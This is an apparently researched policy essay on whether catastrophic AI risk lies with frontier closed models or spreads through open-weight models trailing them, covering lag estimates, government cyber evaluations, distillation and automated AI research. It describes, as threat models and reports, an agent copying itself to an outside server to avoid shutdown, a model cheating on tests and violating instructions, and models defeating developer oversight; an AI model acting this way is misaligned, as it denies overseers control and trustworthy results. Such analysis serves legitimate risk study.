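# Whether catastrophic AI risk lies with the most capable models or spreads with open-weight models close behind them

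## The two views and what they disagree about

Researchers and officials who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence disagree about where it would come from. Some point to the handful of companies that build the most capable systems. Others point to models a few months behind, because several companies publish those for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterward.

For most governments, this is a question about where to assign a few people and a little money. Almost every state other than the United States and China is a non-leading state, meaning that no company on its territory builds AI at the highest level yet reached. Such a government has few officials who know the technology well, and it cannot give orders to a laboratory in California. It could use its influence on the leading companies and the states that host them, by pressing for international rules or offering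 staff to help test new systems. Or it could prepare its own hospitals, power grid and biology laboratories for a time when unknown people have capable models, though a small team will struggle to do both jobs well.

### Open and closed models

Both views concern general-purpose models, which can write prose, program a computer or answer questions about chemistry without being built for one specific task. Each model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training examples. Anyone with the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model.

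A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Other people use it through the developer's website or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which have been downloaded more than 75 million times since January 2025 from Hugging Face, a public repository, according to Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026).

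People often call such models "open source", which claims too much. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out, many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or much of the code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch. (Anyone can still repurpose it, and for questions of risk that is the part that counts.)

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces the benefits and risks of open weights to the same few properties. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to a foreign company, but running models locally also means the developer does not see how people use them. Users can retrain a model to work in a language its developer neglected or to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot delete the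 copies people have already downloaded.

### The frontier and the models just behind it

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, either overall or in one domain such as cyberattack. A near-frontier model matches what the frontier could do some months to about a year earlier. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. DeepSeek's V4 is a fair example of a near-frontier model. When DeepSeek released a preview of it in April 2026, DT Next's *AI Hegemony* (2026) reported that it trailed the leading American models at writing code and that the gap was narrowing.

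Two definitions of "frontier AI" are in use, and they give different results in the cases that matter here. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) defines it by rank, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it by danger, as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Suppose the best model in March can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and by December several better models exist. The March model is then no longer a frontier model under the first definition, but it still is under the second. If an equally capable model is free to download by then, it can give the novice the same help whichever definition is used.

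### The dangers at issue

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. In this debate, it mainly refers to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, someone with no laboratory training might follow a model's instructions to grow and release a pathogen.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. For example, an agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) might copy itself to an outside server when its operators try to shut it down, and keep running there. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations. It uses the term more narrowly, only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

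Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. A company might have thousands of copies of its best model design the next one, which would then do the same job faster. This need not harm anyone directly, but the worry is that progress would keep accelerating and new systems would arrive faster than anyone could examine them.

### The two claims

The frontier view is that the gravest risks come from the few most capable systems, and that models some months behind add comparatively little. Its adherents conclude that policy should concentrate on those few systems. Even one attack would count heavily against this view if the attacker killed a great many people with the help of a year-old open-weight model and could not have done so without it. So would a near-frontier system that escaped its operators' control and did damage on that scale.

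The diffusion view is that grave risk spreads to many actors as developers publish near-frontier weights. Its adherents conclude that policy should prepare society for that spread. They would be wrong about the risk if published models gave attackers little beyond what they can already get from search engines and existing tools (the question of marginal risk). They would also be wrong if defenders reliably used the months before publication to fix the weaknesses a new capability exposed.

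Shakeel Hashim raised the diffusion worry in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025), after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that some later model will be, and that if nobody checks before it is published, nobody can undo the mistake. His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after the original was taken down.

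Either claim is compatible with supporting or opposing open weights. Someone may believe that publishing weights spreads grave risk and still favour it, because it also gives outside scientists access to models and keeps a few firms from deciding for everyone how a model may behave. Kapoor and colleagues count both among the benefits. A state that doesn't lead in AI has its own reason to find that argument appealing, since without published weights it depends entirely on foreign companies for access to capable models.

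### Where a danger appears, whether it stays there, and who can act

These are separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all.

Dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier almost by definition, since that is where the most capable models are, but there are exceptions. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) observes that a model can trail the leaders on broad tests and still do something worrying in a single field. A model can also gain capabilities after release, through other people's work. The UK government's discussion paper noted that better prompts, added tools and further training on good data can all raise what a model can do, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Anyone with easy access to the trained model can try these methods, and the developer may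 never learn of the results.

Whether a danger stays at the frontier depends partly on money. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a finished model costs vastly less, so, as Anderljung and colleagues reasoned, many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than can afford to make one. They described several ways for a capability to get out:

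- A developer publishes the weights.
- Another developer builds something as good. DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, while outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.
- Someone takes or leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted it on several websites against Meta's terms.
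- Someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation. A Stanford team spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT this way, starting from LLaMA.

Anderljung and colleagues warned that these cases need not be typical. The argument has another gap, because a capability can spread while the danger shrinks. A model that finds holes in software is much less useful to an attacker once the owners have patched them. Anderljung and colleagues compared frontier models to newly found security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has a fix. The protection a delay provides therefore depends on how defenders use their preparation time, the period in which they can act on a new capability before it is available without safeguards.

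Who can reduce the risk depends on whether a model's weights are public. With a closed model, the developer can restrict users or cut them off. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, accordingly placed responsibility for frontier systems on well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of this control. It can still attach a licence, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence expressly forbade. Kapoor and colleagues see some room for commercial services that host downloaded models to monitor their use, but none where people run a model on their own machines. The remaining option is to protect those who might be harmed, which any government can work on.

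So even if dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, it doesn't follow that a small state should spend its effort there. The danger might spread within the year, or it might stay inside a company the state can't influence. Similarly, the fact that nobody can recall published weights doesn't mean a government should prepare at home, since persuading the one company about to publish may take far less effort.

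### Where the terms came from

Much of this vocabulary dates from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared that July, with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous capabilities can arise without warning, safeguards on a model in use can fail, and models proliferate. The third reason is the diffusion worry, which was thus already present in a founding text of the frontier view. They wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They suggested initially identifying the relevant models by the amount of computation used in training, the idea behind the compute thresholds that later entered law. They thought open publication was often a public good, but wanted an exception for models that might be dangerous.

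In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and assigns a particularly strong responsibility to developers working there. Most of those countries, including Kenya, Chile and the Philippines, had no frontier AI developers.

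The discussions behind the declaration were less one-sided than its wording. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, reports that participants in one session noted that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities. Although the summit was about frontier AI, the summary on what frontier developers should do ends with the diffusion view, suggesting that society may need more resilience for a world in which the proliferation of capable AI systems "is the norm".

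The other strand came out of an argument over whether developers should publish weights at all. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described that argument as "contentious and challenging" after the summit. On the cautious side, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weighed the risks of open release against its benefits and looked at other ways to achieve the same goals. Kapoor and colleagues answered the cautious literature in February 2024, arguing that existing studies mostly failed to show how much danger open models added to that already posed by closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces this framing to an earlier policy brief. Today's diffusion view largely takes the publication of capable models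 for granted and focuses on what everybody else should do about it.

### How both views can be true

The answer may differ from one danger to another. A recipe for a weapon remains just as dangerous when a better model exists, so misuse could begin at the frontier and then spread to whoever downloads the next open-weight release. Being ahead may matter more in automated AI research, because a model that rediscovers last year's methods does not advance the frontier, although it might help a lagging developer catch up. Loss of control is harder to place. It could depend mainly on how capable the system is, which would put the risk at the frontier, or on how many people run capable systems carelessly, which would mean the risk spreads with open-weight models.

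DeepSeek's release policy, published on 3 December 2026, sorts risks similarly. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the global frontier. It can publish a model that falls below the open-weight level, but requires further analysis, safeguards and approval for one at or above it. At the highest tier, it will not release weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. DeepSeek could therefore withhold a model's weights because of its cyberattack capabilities even if it found the model unremarkable at manipulation.

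## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How soon a danger at the frontier reaches the public depends on the lag, which needs a more exact definition than "a few months behind". Pick some level of capability and call it *c*. Then:

lag(*c*) = date an open-weight model first reaches *c* − date a closed model first reached *c*

If a closed model first completed a particular network attack in February and an open-weight model first did so in June, the lag for that attack is four months. The lag can differ for other capabilities. If no open-weight model has reached a capability yet, we can know only how long the lag has lasted so far.

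The capability gap is the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a mix of hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in June scored 60.

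The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones matters most to the view that catastrophic risk spreads with open-weight models, because a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. For the view that the risk lies with the most capable models, the size of the capability gap matters more.

Converting a lag in months into a gap in capability requires an assumption about the pace of progress. One common measure of capability is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a success rate of about 50%. If task length doubles every 4 months, a lag of *L* months means task length is shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/4). That factor is 2 for a 4-month lag and about 3.4 for a 7-month lag. So when the best closed model has a task length of 16 hours, an open-weight model 7 months behind has one of just under 5 hours.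 If task length doubled every 2 months instead, the same 7-month lag would mean a factor of about 11. The capability gap can therefore widen when progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same.

According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated that AI hacking capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. By those estimates, closed models are ahead by a factor of 2.

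### The British study of hacking skills

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed comparison of open-weight and closed models in a dangerous field. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. AISI chose two candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that did about as well.

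AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years in the field and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The 70 tasks come from a larger set of 96, and the same closed models came closest when AISI ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task.

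The other test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for a model to break into. It has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must plan and carry out the rest alone, using at most 100 million tokens. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is not quite seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

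AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the network attack. The narrowing therefore depends heavily on one company's release, and the gap could widen again if the next few releases disappoint.

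The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

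AISI acknowledges that it did little to adapt its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The results also don't cover other fields, such as biology.

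In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether later open-weight models will make similar jumps.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In overall capability, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

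### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, the best open-weight model trailed by four months.

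"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of its data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

The average capability gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That is much closer to the stricter estimate of the lag than to the more generous four months that people tend to quote.

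In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. By Epoch's estimates, the gap in general capabilities then grew slightly, while AISI found that the gap in cyber skills shrank. The two organisations measured different skills over different periods, and choosing a stricter test changes the estimated lag by much more than a month.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest figures. It uses another Artificial Analysis score, the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.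 By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases each day until a better open-weight model appears. Lags measured on release days are therefore always smaller than averages over every day, such as Epoch's.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind closed models. So if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights now, the lag on this index would start at about six months.

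The apparent gap also depends on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That gap looks far wider than 337 against 368, though the same company scored the same models. The 18-point gap is also not comparable with the 9 points that separated the leaders in June, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between.

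Open models with similar lags can also differ in usefulness. DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. But they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the summer of 2026, capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

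### The hardest tasks

An average can hide a capability that open-weight models lack altogether. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They used two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, code that turns the flaw into an attack, and it earns partial credit for reaching milestones. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The leaders' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's zero below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reproduces the institutes' charts.

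| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored a little under half as much as the leading models. On complete exploits it scored zero, while the leaders averaged 20. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run.

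Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times out of ten. An attacker can try more than once, though. If the true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. (One success in ten runs is a very rough basis for that rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.)

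The zero on complete exploits lasted until mid-August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, and that Mythos Preview, released about four months earlier, was the first model to do so. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so other evidence is useful. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 29 October report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

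Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's cyber index and gives a longer lag for the same model. The two figures are compatible because building one complete exploit is easier than hacking as well as Mythos Preview across a whole set of tasks. The date of the first working exploit may matter more to a defender, since an attacker needs only one.

### Which way the estimates err

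Public test results make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Part of that contrast arises because nearly every strong model scores close to the maximum on GPQA. But Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

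A model can also score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular. In these tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

The starting date for measuring the lag is also uncertain. Epoch and Raschka point out that closed developers may have stronger models than they release, so the lag could be longer if it is counted from the date a capability first existed rather than the date of its public release. The earlier date is the right one to use for dangers that could arise inside a company before release.

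Other errors can instead make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Testers rarely put as much work into drawing out an open-weight model's full ability as a determined user would. They could also lower its scores by running it badly. To guard against this, CAISI first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's own scores on two tests. The number of tokens a tester allows also greatly affects results. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at the firm's own doubling time.

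Nobody has shown that an open-weight model would gain as much from extra tokens, and GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's range with plenty of tokens still available. But these models are cheap to run and people can keep improving them after release, so a test in the first weeks is closer to a minimum than a maximum of what they can do. I would not shorten Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag in general capability for this reason, since the stricter comparison and the private tests both suggest a longer lag.

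### What lets followers catch up

Better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 to train V3.2, released in December 2025. By these estimates, V3.2 took a fifth of the compute, and it scores about 20 points higher on Epoch's index.

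Some of the biggest gains come late in development, when developers take a base model already trained on a huge amount of text and use post-training to improve it for particular kinds of work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai had released a model that completed none of the 41 exploits, and two months later it had one that could build them, without training a new base model.

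Distillation is the most disputed explanation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 has strong general scores but is weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone training a model on Fable's outputs would collect few examples of such attacks. The two institutes did not draw this inference. If it is right, a developer can slow the spread of a dangerous skill by blocking outputs that demonstrate it, but only until other developers learn to train for it themselves, as Z.ai says it did.

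Trailing companies also learn from one another. Any other company can build on Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example. Moonshot published a technical report along with the weights, and TechInformed notes that the licence lets others modify the model and distribute the result.

A shortage of chips may now widen the gap. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases as a result. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware said the gap, which it put at three to six months, could grow to about nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days at release, which doesn't yet support that forecast, but a chip shortage would take some months to affect finished models. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese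 company Huawei, which would reduce the effect of the shortage if they prove good enough.

Developers can also widen the gap by withholding weights. If DeepSeek does this with a dangerous model under its December policy, open-weight models fall further behind even if the company's research keeps pace with the frontier.

### Having the weights and running them

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. The Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would take up 20 of them, with almost no room left for the text the model is working on. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

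A thousand separate copies at one byte per weight would need at least 20,000 chips. A single copy can handle many requests at once, so a thousand simultaneous tasks need fewer than a thousand copies. The total work someone can do still depends on how many chips they have.

Renting is far easier. At the prices AISI used, a thousand full attempts at its network attack would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with V4-Pro. However, a renter has to trust that the hosting company isn't watching. People who want complete privacy on a home computer have to wait for smaller models to catch up, which Epoch AI found in August 2025 takes up to a year. A criminal group planning one attack can therefore use rented machines or an older model, but a company that wants thousands of AI researchers working around the clock needs a data centre, even if the weights are free.

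## Why automated AI research and loss of control are expected first at the frontier

Few companies have data centres of that size, and those that do use their strongest models for their own research before selling access to them. The main argument for the frontier view is based on this practice. The models do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and few others have enough compute to copy that work. Each improvement also makes the next model a better researcher, so a small lead could grow. If a model eventually becomes able to defeat its developer's oversight, it will therefore probably be one of these frontier models, running inside the company that built it.

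Some of these steps are better supported than others. Even if all of them hold, they would show only that the danger arises first at the frontier, not that it stays there.

### Models at work before release

Most developers' safety policies focus on testing a model before they release it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, explains why that can be too late. It compares such tests with crash tests for cars, where the main risk is to the customer. A car poses little danger before it is sold, but an unreleased model may already be writing code on the company's servers.

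Companies have good commercial reasons to automate AI research. The safety organisation Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, describes AI research talent as these companies' most valuable and scarce resource. A company that automates the work can pull ahead without showing its competitors anything. Apollo Research therefore expects that the most advanced systems will "first, and maybe exclusively, exist behind closed doors". In that case, public rankings would no longer show where the frontier was.

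Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI heavily in their own work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

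### How research can feed on itself

Much AI research aims to raise software efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. If AI systems do the research, more efficient software also lets the company run more or better researchers on the same chips. Davidson guessed in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023) that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought a system able to fully automate AI research might speed up software progress tenfold, unless bottlenecks prevented it. He and others have since developed the argument at the research group Forethought.

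The outcome depends on how much efficiency a company gets for its effort:

r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. The easy ideas run out first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. To keep the doublings coming at a steady pace, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time. At r = 0.5 that factor is 4. The AI researchers supply only a factor of 2, so the next doubling takes twice as long. At r = 2 the factor is about 1.4, the AI researchers supply more than enough, and the next doubling takes only 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take this many months:

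| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third doubling | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth doubling | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |

So progress speeds up by itself when r is above 1, and continues at an ever slower pace when r is below 1. If r were just above 1, the acceleration would be hard to notice. At r = 1.1, efficiency would have to double eleven times before the pace of progress doubled.

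At r = 2, however, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real process can do that, so the acceleration must eventually end. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect "growth spurts" that stop when AI has exhausted the improvements it is good at finding. For example, if a program already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, further work can at most double its speed.

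They put r at about 1, because on the estimates they use, software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. That would leave a fully automated laboratory right on the border. No laboratory is fully automated, however, so they need a second quantity. Call it *s*, the number of doublings of research effort that one doubling of software efficiency produces. In the table *s* was 1. In general, progress speeds up by itself if:

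r × s > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *s* from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which they estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, sustaining an acceleration would require research effort to roughly double over those 4.5 points, a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of the productivity gain were still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which compounds to a little under 50% over 4.5 points. This makes *s* about 0.56, and with *r* at 1, the product of *r* and *s* is also about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an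 acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

That conclusion depends on rough numbers. The paper considers the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But it also cites a newer estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the tripling raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the required gain to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough. If the true productivity gain were only twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, it would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r again. The result is better evidence that nobody has yet measured a runaway loop than that none could be starting.

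### When experiments need chips

The table is based on the assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

If AI eliminated the six weeks of thinking and programming in a ten-week project, the other four weeks, spent waiting for experiments to finish, would remain. The project would go only 2.5 times as fast, however clever the AI was. Other slow steps limit the speedup in the same way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it, and their review now holds up the work.

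Better researchers might get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and some improvements, such as better tools and prompts, need little compute to develop. Cunningham and colleagues note that one study of how far researchers can substitute for chips was inconclusive.

A related problem is that some improvements in training methods help mainly in very large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated that efficiency in the initial stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company with brilliant AI researchers but no new chips might therefore soon gain little more from its methods. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

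If chips limit research, a runaway acceleration is less likely, but any acceleration that occurs will favour the companies with the most chips. Those companies also benefit from a slower loop, in which better models bring in money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is under way within individual firms. It could keep a leader ahead even if software progress alone never became self-reinforcing.

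### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI involvement in the company's AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of the work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

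Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude writes a program from a single instruction and a supervisor spends a day checking it, the task counts as led by Claude but may take as long as before.

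In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading this ratio as the number of researchers replaced. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had more compute too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

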